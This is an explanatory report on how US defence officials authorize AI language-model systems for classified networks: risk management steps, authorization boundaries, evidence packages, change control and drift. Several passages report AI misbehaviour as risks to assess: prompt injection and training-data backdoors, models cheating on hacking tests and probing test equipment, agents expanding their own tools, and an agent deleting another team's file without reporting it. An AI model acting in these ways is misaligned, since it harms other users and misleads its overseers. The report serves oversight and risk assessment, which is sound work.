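# Accreditation and authorization of AI systems on classified government networks

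## What it means to authorize a system on a classified network

Authorization is the procedure by which a government official decides that a computer system may run and accepts the remaining security risk in a written decision called an authorization to operate (ATO). Many people still call authorization by its older name, accreditation. It matters most on classified networks, which are closed and carry state secrets, because one badly secured machine can expose the data on many others.

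The US military has also had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on its classified networks since late 2024. A language model makes the official's decision harder because its supplier may replace it with a new version within months and its users keep finding new uses for it. The best public documentation of how officials handle this comes from the United States, especially the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

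### Levels, networks and clouds

Under a 2009 executive order, the US government classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Some intelligence is also marked sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which limits access to people whom an agency has admitted to a particular compartment. The marking protects sources and methods, which a reader may be able to work out from the intelligence itself.

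The Pentagon keeps separate networks for different classification levels, so even someone with a security clearance can't open a Secret file on an ordinary office computer. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the Pentagon's core network, decides what may connect to them. DISA's *Defense Information System Network Connection Process Guide* (2023) lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for Secret data, and JWICS for Top Secret and SCI data.

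Cloud services have a parallel scale of "impact levels". *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, places impact levels 4 and 5 (IL4 and IL5) below the classified threshold. Both cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and IL5 applies when the system counts as a "national security system". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists IL6 for information up to Secret and IL7 for highly restricted data. IL6 therefore corresponds roughly to SIPRNet, and IL7 to the networks above it. When a vendor announces a military product with IL5 clearance, that clearance does not cover classified networks.

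### Why one official has to sign

The procedure is legally based on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). According to Carroll, the act makes each agency's head and chief information officer responsible for protecting its information and systems, with oversight from Congress and the White House budget office. The act also relies on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the Risk Management Framework (RMF) as the procedure for complying. An agency head cannot read the security file of every system, so the authority is delegated to an authorizing official, a senior government leader who issues the ATO and is accountable for it. Private contractors may carry out the security assessment but may not accept the risk.

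No useful system is perfectly secure. A laboratory can measure how far a system meets a list of requirements, but it cannot settle whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Someone has to weigh that risk against the need for the system, and the government wants that person to be a named government official. This idea is older than FISMA. *Introduction to Certification and Accreditation* (1994), a guide from the National Security Agency's National Computer Security Center, states that the decision "affixes security responsibility" with the official who signs.

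The official who signs an authorization is accountable for a breach, but nobody is accountable for a delay. Carroll points out that authorizing officials are not responsible for how fast a system reaches its users or for what their requirements cost. They are legally and institutionally safe if they ask for more documents, but exposed if they approve a system that later leaks. Program managers (who must deliver the system) blame slow reviews, officials blame incomplete paperwork, and contractors blame changing requirements. Carroll relied on documents and practitioners' experience and found no government data on how long authorizations take, so the account is better evidence about incentives than about the length of delays.

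In an ATO, the official approves a particular combination of people, procedures and technology for a particular mission. Under current rules, the same software with different users and a different purpose needs its own ATO. Program managers and vendors often mistakenly believe that an approval from another program, or a place on a list of approved software, lets them install the same product anywhere.

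### A database goes through the steps

An example shows what the RMF produces during the process. Suppose a military headquarters wants to put a searchable database of Secret reports on SIPRNet for its analysts. The database is ordinary software with no AI in it.

The first step is to prepare. The program manager looks for an authorizing official responsible for the database and learns which templates and test methods that official expects and how much risk they will accept. The manager also draws the authorization boundary, which defines everything the ATO will cover and here might include the database servers, the search page and the administrators' accounts. Carroll argues that a first-time applicant loses a disproportionate share of the total time in these early stages. Some officials keep their forms on internal portals that outsiders cannot open. One cybersecurity firm reviewed 20 of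 its own authorization projects and found that they took up to 36 months and that more than half had lost time over credentials or portal access. The sample is small and comes from a single firm, but the complaint fits the other accounts Carroll gathered.

Next the manager categorizes the system by judging how much harm would follow if someone stole the reports, altered them or made them unavailable. The written category determines the control baseline, the standard set of security requirements for systems of that kind. For a store of Secret reports, the classification is not in doubt. Other cases can be harder to judge, because some guidance allows commanders to declare their own systems to be national security systems, and Carroll observes that commanders tend to think their systems are critical.

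The third step is to select controls. A control is a single security requirement, for example that every analyst must log in under a personal account, or that the system must record each search in a log that administrators cannot erase. NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls, and the baseline for most military and intelligence systems includes several hundred. NIST intends each organization to tailor the list to its mission. This step produces a security plan that states which controls apply to the database and who will supply them.

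Engineers then implement the controls, and staff write the rules that people must follow, such as who approves a new account. Each control produces evidence, called artifacts, such as scan results, access policies and descriptions of procedures. The database can inherit some controls that are already in place, such as the data centre's guards, the network's firewalls and a shared login service, so the headquarters does not have to build everything itself. An application designed to run on one of the government's pre-approved software platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of the controls on the list.

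In the assessment step, an assessor checks the plan against the actual system by reading the documents, interviewing staff and inspecting the configuration, then writes a report on which controls work and which fall short. The report's value depends heavily on the assessor. Carroll found that assessments ranged from phone conversations to paper reviews to physical audits, and reports that assessors have asked for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud system.

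The authorizing official receives the authorization package, which contains the plan, the assessor's findings and the team's proposals for fixing the problems found. The official can refuse authorization or grant one of the three types DISA recognizes: a full authorization to operate (ATO), an ATO with conditions, or an interim authorization to test, which permits only trials. If the hypothetical database still lacked encrypted backups, the official might grant an ATO on the condition that the team add them by a deadline. An ATO can last up to three years, though a program with only one year of guaranteed funding may get a one-year ATO.

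A system that is authorized to run still needs separate permission to connect to the network. Before DISA lets a new enclave (a local network under one authority) join, the enclave's owner must register the connection and show the signed authorization document, which carries an identifier for that specific connection. DISA warns that it will report connections that break the rules to the command that defends the Pentagon's networks so that they can be disconnected.

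The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the database runs. Staff track changes to its configuration, retest the controls and report the results to the official, so that the package stays accurate. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014. Carroll judges that organizations rarely achieve it because the few people available to do it must also review new applications, so officials instead wait to review a system again until its ATO expires.

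### Who may decide

The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates authority to the military services and the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations). These organizations assign authorizing officials by mission or technology. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with separate officials for aircraft, finance, space operations, logistics and other areas. Many are generals or civilians of equal rank. One official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems.

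Authorizing officials' responsibilities overlap. Carroll gives the example of a system that monitors buildings on an Air Force base, which could fall under the official for civil engineering, the one for security forces, or both. A system that several services use may need a decision from each of them, unless one official agrees to rely on another's assessment, an arrangement known as reciprocity. No central directory lists the officials and their powers, so program managers ask around. Some look for whoever has the shortest queue or the lightest requirements, a practice informally called "authorizing official shopping".

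A military system that stores or processes SCI needs an ATO from an intelligence official as well as one from the Pentagon official. The intelligence official's authority comes from the chief information officer of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who delegates to the parts of the intelligence community. The hypothetical database needs only the Pentagon official's ATO as long as it holds only Secret reports outside any compartment. If the headquarters wanted to add raw intercepts, which agencies usually protect as SCI, it would need the second ATO and a different network. A few military officials hold delegations from both sides and answer to both. Carroll expects the double requirement to become a more frequent obstacle as more military operations use raw intelligence.

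The two chains also follow different rules. Under DISA's guide, Pentagon components follow the department's own RMF instruction, while intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503. Another body, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, authorizes defence contractors' classified networks.

### From accreditation to the RMF

In the 1990s the procedure was called certification and accreditation. Certification was the technical analysis of how far a system met its security requirements, and accreditation was management's formal acceptance of responsibility for running it at a given level of risk. The National Computer Security Center's 1994 guide listed what an accreditation normally specified, including the safeguards, the threat, the connections to other systems and the period of validity, and called the signatory the Designated Approving Authority. The Pentagon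 later codified this practice in the DoD Information Assurance Certification and Accreditation Process (DIACAP), which it replaced with the RMF in the mid-2010s. DISA added instructions for the change to its guide in November 2014. The RMF introduced new vocabulary, put more emphasis on monitoring, and ended the interim authorization to operate, which had let systems run before a final decision. Some of what reformers now ask for is not new, since the 1994 guide already described certification and accreditation as "continuing and dynamic processes". In 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor to the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct.

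### Language models reach the classified networks

By most public accounts, Anthropic's Claude was the first large language model cleared for classified networks, and it ran on other companies' infrastructure. Fortune (2026) traces the arrangement to a 2024 deal in which the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services supplied the secure software platform and the cloud that hosted the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* dates the clearance to late 2024 and describes Anthropic as the first AI company to get through the Pentagon's classified hurdles. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to operate on these networks, though intelligence agencies may have run others secretly.

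Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that in this deployment Claude sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and had no connection to anything that could produce a physical effect. The headquarters in the invented example could add a similar assistant, a language model that answers analysts' questions from the store of Secret reports. The model would be one more component in the authorization package, and the RMF steps would stay in the same order. If the headquarters later allowed the assistant to use tools to take actions, it would go beyond the use that Kahn describes.

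In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help develop AI workflows for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Seven months later, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was still the only one of the four companies' models on the military's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified ones.

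The Pentagon then entered a contract dispute with Anthropic over its demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", because Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk and gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. OpenAI announced a classified deal within hours of the designation, and ExecutiveGov reported that xAI had signed one for Grok. These deals did not remove the need for authorization. Scientific American noted that any replacement for Claude still had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system.

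On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the group of AI companies working on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will deploy their technology at IL6 and IL7: SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection (a young company backed by NVIDIA), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the morning's press release listed seven companies and that Oracle joined later that day.

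These are agreements to deploy. The Pentagon's announcement gave no dates and mentioned no ATO. Its only usage figure, 1.3 million people in five months, is for GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, and does not measure classified use. When ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on that portal on 31 August, they were cleared for IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Even at that level, nobody could log in to ChatGPT until almost seven months after OpenAI announced the product on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing in between.

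The courts have split over Anthropic's exclusion. A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but the company had also challenged a separate designation under a different statute. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

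The best public evidence on classified systems comes from one official, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that everything on Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and targeting, had moved "months ago", and that its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. So models from at least two of the eight companies appear to be in classified use. Michael did not name a model from any of the other six as running on Maven, and by early December no public report had confirmed that the end-of-September target was met. He also did not explain how the replacements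 were authorized within a few months, when practitioners say the procedure takes far longer for newcomers. This may be largely because Palantir's platform was already in place.

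## What the authorization package contains when the system includes a model

The Pentagon authorizes whole systems and treats a model as one part of a system. A new language model can therefore be added to a platform that already has an authorization to operate (ATO) on a classified network without a separate ATO. What the authorizing official reviews depends on where the system's boundary is drawn.

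### Drawing the boundary

The authorization boundary marks where the system ends. NIST's glossary entry for *system boundary* excludes separately authorized systems, even if they are connected to the system. A program manager may propose the boundary, but the authorizing official decides it under *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (DoD, 2022), a binding instruction. The boundary follows responsibility, so it need not match the cabling or firewalls, and two servers in the same rack can fall under different authorizations to operate (ATOs).

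An AI system that exchanges data with anything outside its boundary needs an interconnection security agreement, which records what passes between the two systems and what protects it. Without the agreement, network defenders might mistake the AI system's traffic for an intruder's, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025).

The boundary of an AI system usually contains a model and the infrastructure that hosts it. The infrastructure is the computing power, storage, network and supporting services, which the guide likens to "a security wrapper" around the model. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, plus the code needed to run them. The official also approves a mission use, meaning who asks the model questions, about what, and what they do with the answers. Faults can occur in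 any of the three. An unpatched server is a fault in the infrastructure, and a weakness planted during training is a fault in the model. If an analyst pastes an unchecked answer into a target list, the fault is in the use, even if the model and infrastructure worked as designed.

### Why the model gets no ATO

Under the 2022 instruction, technology below the system level doesn't need an ATO, but it must go through a procedure called Assess Only. The instruction's examples are hardware, software, system components and external services. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) adds commercial applications, managed mobile apps and open-source software. In each case, someone checks the item's security, and the owner of a larger system adds the item to that system and is responsible for it there.

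The July 2025 version of the DoD guide applies this rule to AI. The infrastructure needs an ATO. The model goes through a form of Assess Only called Assess and Incorporate, and the resulting evidence joins the infrastructure's authorization package. The two efforts can run in parallel. Once the model is ready, an assessor reviews the combined package and sends it to the authorizing official. The same rule applies whether the model runs on a local server, in a cloud, in a weapon or on a small device in the field.

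Most of the guide is advice, and military organizations may meet the binding requirements in their own way. The 2022 instruction does not list AI models among its examples of technology below the system level, so classifying them that way depends on the guide's interpretation. That interpretation still stood in July 2026, when the online library of the DoW CIO, the Pentagon's chief information officer, listed both documents. The department had announced a successor to the RMF months earlier.

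The main effect of Assess Only is that nobody accepts the model's risk separately, because the only signature is the one on the system's ATO. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization, although the authorizing official can demand one. The model's assessment can still be as rigorous as the infrastructure's.

### The invented assistant and what it inherits

The invented headquarters that put a database of Secret reports on SIPRNet now wants to add an assistant that lets 200 analysts type questions into a web page. A search program finds relevant passages in the reports and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer with references. The headquarters chose an open-weight model, whose weights customers can download, and runs its own copy on virtual servers rented on a shared government platform. The model does not learn from the reports. It cannot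 send messages, change files or start other programs, though the headquarters hopes to give it such tools later.

The hypothetical assistant's authorization boundary includes the document store, the search program, the web page, the virtual servers and the model, along with the standing instructions for how the model should answer. The underlying platform has its own ATO and is outside the boundary, but the assistant depends on it for many of its controls.

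The assistant inherits these controls, as the database did, and the platform's operator is responsible for them. According to passages from NIST's RMF publication that the software company Rise8 reproduces, a provider of shared controls submits its own package, and an authorizing official who finds the risk acceptable issues a "common control authorization". An official has therefore already accepted the risk of the inherited controls, but without considering this assistant.

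The estimate of more than 80 percent comes from Carroll, who cites no dataset for it, and applies to software designed to run on such a platform. If the hypothetical assistant had a baseline of 400 controls, the platform would cover more than 320 and leave the headquarters fewer than 80. This would save a lot of paperwork, but the percentage counts every control equally, regardless of importance. For example, locking the data centre doesn't stop a model from inventing a reference. The headquarters would still have to decide which analysts may draw on which reports, what text reaches the model and how to check its output, and these controls bear most directly on the model.

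Some controls are hybrid, with the work split between provider and user. For example, the platform may store logs securely, while the headquarters must ensure that the assistant sends its questions and answers there. Inherited evidence also goes out of date. Carroll describes program managers copying a cloud provider's assessment into their own package by hand, where it stays unchanged after the provider is reassessed.

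### What the model's evidence can show

The guide calls for several kinds of evidence about a model. Most come from ordinary software security, and some of these apply to language models better than others.

The headquarters begins with the model's origin. For the invented assistant, it files the supplier's name, the licence and a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of weights. If the fingerprint matches the one the supplier published, nobody has altered the file on the way. But the fingerprint would also match if the model had been compromised at the supplier. The threats in the guide include an attacker who tampers with training data to plant a weakness that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input.

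A record of the model's training data could help here by describing where the data came from and how reliable it was. An official may reject a model whose supplier cannot account for its data. For a large language model, though, the record can only summarize an enormous body of text, and an assessor cannot predict from a summary how the model will answer a given question. The record would matter more if the headquarters trained the model further on its own Secret reports. Attackers can sometimes infer from a model's answers what its training data contained, so the weights might then need protection as Secret material.

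The software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. In the invented assistant's package, it would name the program that runs the model and the code libraries it uses. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, staff can check the list to see whether the system uses it. The weights would appear as a single entry at most, with no information about what the model learned in training. The 2025 guide called for this list where applicable. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September, goes further and requires machine-readable evidence of composition, build integrity and application security for all software on the department's networks. It also calls for provenance, a verifiable history of where software came from and how its makers built it. These requirements will make it harder for suppliers to leave these items out, but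 even a better list of components won't describe a model's behaviour.

Scans have a similar limit. A vulnerability scanner compares installed software with catalogues of known flaws, and an integrity check confirms that files have not changed. Both are useful for the hypothetical assistant's servers, but neither can detect whether the model is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a report causes the model to ignore its standing instructions. The attack can work even if the code has no flaws. If a scan finds a serious flaw in the infrastructure, administrators fix it and the AI team retests the model, because the repair may have affected how the model runs. If the administrators cannot fix the flaw, the official can refuse authorization or document why the system should run anyway.

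Test results are the only part of the package that records what the model does. The guide asks for results from both cybersecurity tests and tests of the model itself. The model tests show how one version answered certain questions under certain settings. But a language model may answer the same question differently the next day, and 200 analysts will soon ask questions that no tester tried.

Change records tie all this evidence to a particular version of the system. For the hypothetical assistant, they would identify the weights, standing instructions and search settings, and who approved each change. Staff can also use them to restore an earlier version when something breaks. But rewording one sentence of the standing instructions could change thousands of answers, and the record would contain only the new sentence, not its effect on those answers.

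The guide acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much of this is enough, and it leaves the AI team to agree with the authorizing official on what each checkpoint must establish. Carroll describes a hypothetical drone program in which this goes badly. The assessor has never dealt with AI and asks for documents that cannot exist for a model, and the two sides spend weeks devising substitutes. The example cannot show how common the problem is, but nothing in the guide would prevent it. The 2022 instruction requires authorizing officials to have relevant expertise in the technology they authorize, but according to Carroll, many lack deep familiarity with every system in their queue and take a complete, familiar-looking package as a sign of rigour. Such a package is weak evidence of rigour for a language model, because the most familiar documents reveal the least about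 its behaviour.

### The finished package

The package contains the security plan, the assessor's report, the proposed fixes (which the DoD instruction calls plans of action and milestones), and the decision document. Evidence about the model goes into these documents.

The invented assistant's security plan describes the boundary and the 200 users, lists the controls, and marks each one as inherited, shared or the headquarters' own. It also explains any departure from the standard baseline. The assessment report contains the assessor's findings on the servers and the search program, and the evidence on the model. Suppose that in 6 of 100 attempts, the assessor got the model to follow instructions planted in a report. The assessment report would include this result, and a plan of action and milestones would list the weakness, its remedy, the person responsible and a deadline.

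Prompt injection has no complete remedy, so a deadline for fixing it makes less sense than a deadline for installing a missing patch. The headquarters could promise to filter incoming reports and test again in three months, but it could not honestly promise to close the item. The official would have to accept some of this risk for as long as the assistant runs. In the decision document, the official might therefore grant the invented assistant an ATO with conditions: only the 200 named analysts may use it, it may only read the reports, and every answer must link to its sources. An official who finds the risk too high can downgrade or revoke the ATO at any time.

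### Where the scheme strains

The hypothetical headquarters holds its own copy of the model. If it instead rents access to a model in a vendor's cloud, and sends each question there with passages from the reports, much of the evidence becomes harder to get. The cloud must have an authorization at the right classification level, and under the guide the model's evidence belongs in the cloud's package. By NIST's definition, the cloud and its model are then outside the headquarters' boundary, even though the model writes every answer.

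The RMF provides for this through an "authorization to use", in which, as Rise8 quotes NIST, one organization accepts the information in another's existing package. The Pentagon's version for clouds starts with DISA, which issues provisional authorizations that a mission's own official can build on. This saves a second inspection of the same data centre. But whoever authorized the cloud did not know about the invented assistant or its analysts, and the headquarters' official may struggle to get access to the evidence. Carroll found that the original authorizing official must approve access to a package by hand, and that officials and vendors sometimes do not know a reusable assessment exists.

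A vendor may also refuse to let the government inspect the weights, which are often its most valuable trade secret. An assessor who had them would still rely mostly on tests, because nobody can read a language model's behaviour off its weights as a programmer reads code. Having the weights would, however, let the headquarters confirm that the file has not changed, run as many tests as it likes without the vendor watching, and keep an old version for comparison. With a closed model, it has to trust the vendor's word on these points or secure them in the contract. The 2022 instruction requires contracts to include specific RMF requirements, so the headquarters needs to raise these points before signing.

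If the evidence remains incomplete, the guide's default is for the team to record the gap in a plan of action and milestones, and for the system to get no more than an ATO with conditions. This works when the missing document is late. But if a vendor never intends to open its weights, the gap has no closing date, and the official must again choose between accepting the risk and refusing the system.

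When many missions share one model, only some of the existing evidence applies to each new use. The guide favours keeping models in a secure catalogue from which other missions can take them. If a logistics unit wanted to use the invented headquarters' assistant to plan fuel deliveries, the fingerprint, the bill of materials and the code scans would apply to its copy as well. But the tests on intelligence questions would provide little evidence of whether the model can read a fuel table, and the access rules for the 200 analysts would be of no use. For reciprocity, the guide therefore requires a review of whether the existing evidence meets the needs of the new use. The *Risk Management* checklist from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) similarly calls for adopters to identify the risks of their own intended use and name their authorizing official.

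Other rules encourage faster reuse. Under the September 2026 instruction, authorizing officials are to accept standard evidence from shared software platforms instead of repeating assessments. And if a senior Pentagon risk committee accepts a system's risk on behalf of the whole department, the 2022 instruction bars the receiving organization from refusing to deploy the system. This is sensible for a firewall, which does much the same job everywhere, but a language model does a different job for each mission. A weakness that one official considered tolerable for 200 analysts could spread to many users who would have judged it differently.

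### Who answers for performance

The guide states that authorizing officials are "not responsible for model performance", though they should consider performance figures when making decisions about risk. This division caused little trouble for the original database. If the search page was slow, users complained to the program manager, and the authorizing official had no reason to care as long as the reports were safe.

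Performance and security are hard to separate in a language model. Suppose the invented assistant summarizes a report and drops the word "unconfirmed". This is a performance problem if it is an ordinary mistake and a security incident if someone planted text in the report to cause it, but the analyst sees the same wrong sentence either way. The guide also lists bias and drift (a gradual decline as conditions move away from the training data) alongside data poisoning among the threats that models face, so an official who has to consider those threats is already considering performance.

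Several parties other than the authorizing official share responsibility for testing and performance. The AI team must test the model until its performance is "within accepted parameters". The guide refers readers to CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit and to each organization's own use cases for what to expect of a model. According to the guide, CDAO and system owners will have to set the thresholds for monitoring. Under the 2022 instruction, the program manager ensures that testing is planned and resourced, and a user representative speaks for users' needs. A separate instruction governs functional testing. The September 2026 instruction adds operational testing, which examines whether software is effective and suitable in realistic missions.

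Many people measure performance under these arrangements, but neither the Pentagon's guide nor its 2022 instruction names an official who must accept a model's error rate in writing, as the authorizing official accepts its security risk. If testers found that the hypothetical assistant left out an important qualification in 3 percent of its summaries, the AI team could report the figure and the program manager could call it good enough. The authorizing official could still treat it as a danger to the mission and might add a condition that analysts open the cited report before they use an answer. The program manager would then have to enforce that condition on 200 people, even though they wanted the assistant so that they could read fewer reports.

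## Which changes to an AI system require a new decision

An authorizing official approves a system as it stands on a particular day, and staff start changing it soon afterwards. Requiring a new signature for every change would be impractical, so the RMF separates changes that staff can approve themselves from those that must go back to the official. This works well for ordinary software, which rarely behaves differently unless someone has altered a file or a setting. But editing one sentence of a language model's instructions can change its answers, and the answers can get worse even when nobody has edited anything.

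### Configuration management and significant change

Configuration management means recording how a system is set up and changing it only through an agreed procedure. Staff compare the running system with the record, which covers software versions, settings and connections. Under the controls in NIST's catalogue, someone proposes a change, someone else analyses its likely effect on security before anyone makes it, and a designated person or board approves or rejects it. Staff then test approved changes and update the record.

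At the hypothetical headquarters, a routine patch to the original database would pass through these steps quickly. A request to open the database to a second network would take longer because it would change who could access the reports, and the board would probably refer it to the authorizing official.

NIST calls a change of this second sort a "significant change", which its RMF publication defines as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Examples include a new or upgraded application, new hardware, altered network services, and a change in how the system processes information. Changes in the system's surroundings can count too, such as a new core mission or credible intelligence that someone is targeting the organization. But an upgraded application is significant only if it meets the definition, so staff have to judge each case. If a change is significant,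 the official may have to reauthorize the system before its ATO expires, although the assessor can focus on the affected controls and reuse earlier results for the rest.

The definition depends on someone predicting a change's effect. An engineer can usually predict the effect of a new firewall rule by reading it, but nobody can reliably predict the effect of a change to a language model. Some of the changes that matter most are also never submitted to the engineer as change requests.

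### How an AI system can change

The table applies these rules, together with the Pentagon's AI guide, to the invented assistant.

| Change | Would comparing files reveal it? | What the rules and guidance call for |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | Yes | Scans and an assessment of the new model; the official decides whether to reauthorize |
| Retraining | Yes | The same, under conditions set before launch |
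| New system prompt | Yes, if the prompt is in the configuration record | Analysis of the effect, as for other settings |
| New documents | Yes, but only that they arrived | A periodic check on what kinds of information the system handles |
| New tools | Usually, in the code and the list of connections | Analysis of the effect; probably a significant change |
| New users or tasks | Users perhaps, tasks no | Review if the mission changes |
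| Shift in incoming data | No | Monitoring, with no standard threshold |

New weights are the easiest change to detect, because changing even one weight changes the file's cryptographic hash. But a mismatched hash doesn't show whether the supplier made a tiny correction or sent a different model. Under the DoD guide, staff should run vulnerability and code scans whenever they add a model. A headquarters that rents its model has no file to compare, so its contract should require notice of each new version and time to test it.

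Retraining also produces new weights, but the organization that runs the model decides when to do it. The guide advises setting the conditions for retraining before the system goes into use. The hypothetical headquarters might decide to retrain whenever the assistant answers fewer than 90 percent of a fixed set of questions correctly. Some models keep learning while people use them, so a fingerprint taken at approval soon stops matching the model. The guide treats when to stop learning as a question of operational risk, because it affects how someone could attack the model. The assistant's weights stay fixed until someone replaces them.

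Editing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, leaves the weights untouched but can have large effects. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but in four models added warnings made cheating more common. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. Hacking exercises are very different from summarizing intelligence reports, so the percentages do not apply to the invented assistant. Still, the experiment is good evidence that nobody can tell from the wording of an edit whether it will help. The headquarters should therefore keep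 the prompt in its configuration record and test each new version.

New documents are harder to manage because they arrive too often for a board to review each one, yet any report that the search program retrieves becomes part of what the model reads. A report might contain planted instructions, or it might supply a fact that lets the assistant combine several Secret facts into something more sensitive. The guide tells data security planners to consider this second risk, called aggregation. It recommends that system owners check whether the system's output now belongs in a different category, at least at every reauthorization. Under a three-year ATO, that minimum could leave three years between checks. The headquarters could do better by requiring approval for the first delivery from any new source and letting routine reports through.

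Adding a tool to an AI system can change the consequences of its mistakes. An assistant that misreads a report gives one analyst a wrong answer, but if it can also send messages, it may pass the error to another headquarters before anyone reads it. The new tool would normally appear in the code and the list of connections. The invented assistant's ATO also allows it only to read reports, so the headquarters would have to go back to the authorizing official even if its own analysis found little added risk. Some AI agents (models connected to tools so that they can take actions) can expand their own memory and toolsets, in which case there may be no change request for a board to review. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats this as a risk to evaluate, under the name "mis-evolution".

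Users may give an AI system new tasks without changing any of its files. Suppose the official approved the hypothetical assistant for finding and summarizing reports, and the 200 analysts then start asking it to rank possible targets. The weights, prompt, tools and accounts are all the same, but a wrong answer could now get someone killed. This use needs a new decision because the official approved only the original one. Staff would find out about the change only by reading the analysts' questions or talking to the analysts.

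### When the weights stay fixed and the data moves

Drift is the decline in a model's performance as real-world conditions become less like its training data. It is the only change in the table that happens without anyone altering the system.

A model can become less accurate without being modified, either because its inputs change or because the correct answers do. A headquarters might start receiving reports from a new region, full of place names and abbreviations that were rare in the model's training data. Staff could notice this by comparing the vocabulary of this month's reports with last year's. The correct answer can also change while the inputs look the same. If two units swap names in a reorganization, a question about one of them reads the same as before, but the model may still associate the name with the old unit. Comparing vocabulary would miss this, so staff would need to test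 the model on questions with known, current answers.

An opponent can also shift the data. The guide warns of "chaff", junk data sent in bulk to influence a system's output, and of queries designed to make monitoring more expensive.

The guide calls monitoring for departures from trained behaviour "of utmost importance", but it lets an official accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all if the reasons are documented in a plan of action and a formal exception to policy. Cybersecurity staff must review the system's controls at least once a year, but that review could miss drift completely, because login rules and firewalls can work perfectly while the system's answers get worse. Someone has to measure the system's behaviour against an earlier record to detect drift.

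Programs usually fix drift by retraining or replacing the model, which creates new weights and more paperwork. A program manager who leaves a declining model alone has no change to report, and so has a reason to delay the fix. The official may see the best-documented changes but miss the decline that made them necessary.

### Telling whether the risk has changed

Adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new authorization, but under the guide the system should get one if its "risk posture" changes.

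This rule is sensible for software that changes every month, but under it the official must judge whether a change is significant before deciding how closely to examine it. Only tests of the model's behaviour can show whether it has become easier to manipulate or more likely to exceed its instructions, and the guide gives no numerical threshold for a significant difference.

Small tests often can't settle the question either. In the earlier example, the assessor got the invented assistant to follow planted instructions in 6 of 100 attempts. If a new version fails in 9 of 100, that looks like a 50 percent increase, but a difference of three attempts could easily be luck. If the true rates were 6 and 9 percent, the assessor would need about 1,200 attempts on each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A program could run that many overnight,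 but a person typing questions could not. With only 100 attempts on each version, an official can't tell whether the risk has risen.

Larger differences occur, even between models from the same vendor. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

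OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, so swapping one for the other would hardly matter on this measure. Google's models differed much more. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. An official who had approved Neon and then treated Hydrogen as a minor variant, because it has the same maker and version number, would have accepted more than twice the rate of cheating.

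Gray Swan did not test classified deployments. A government version may have different training, instructions and tools, and any of these could change the result. The invented assistant also could not create most of the scenarios' hazards while it can only read reports. The tracker is therefore limited evidence of how any model would behave on SIPRNet. It is better evidence that a model's name and maker are poor guides to its behaviour.

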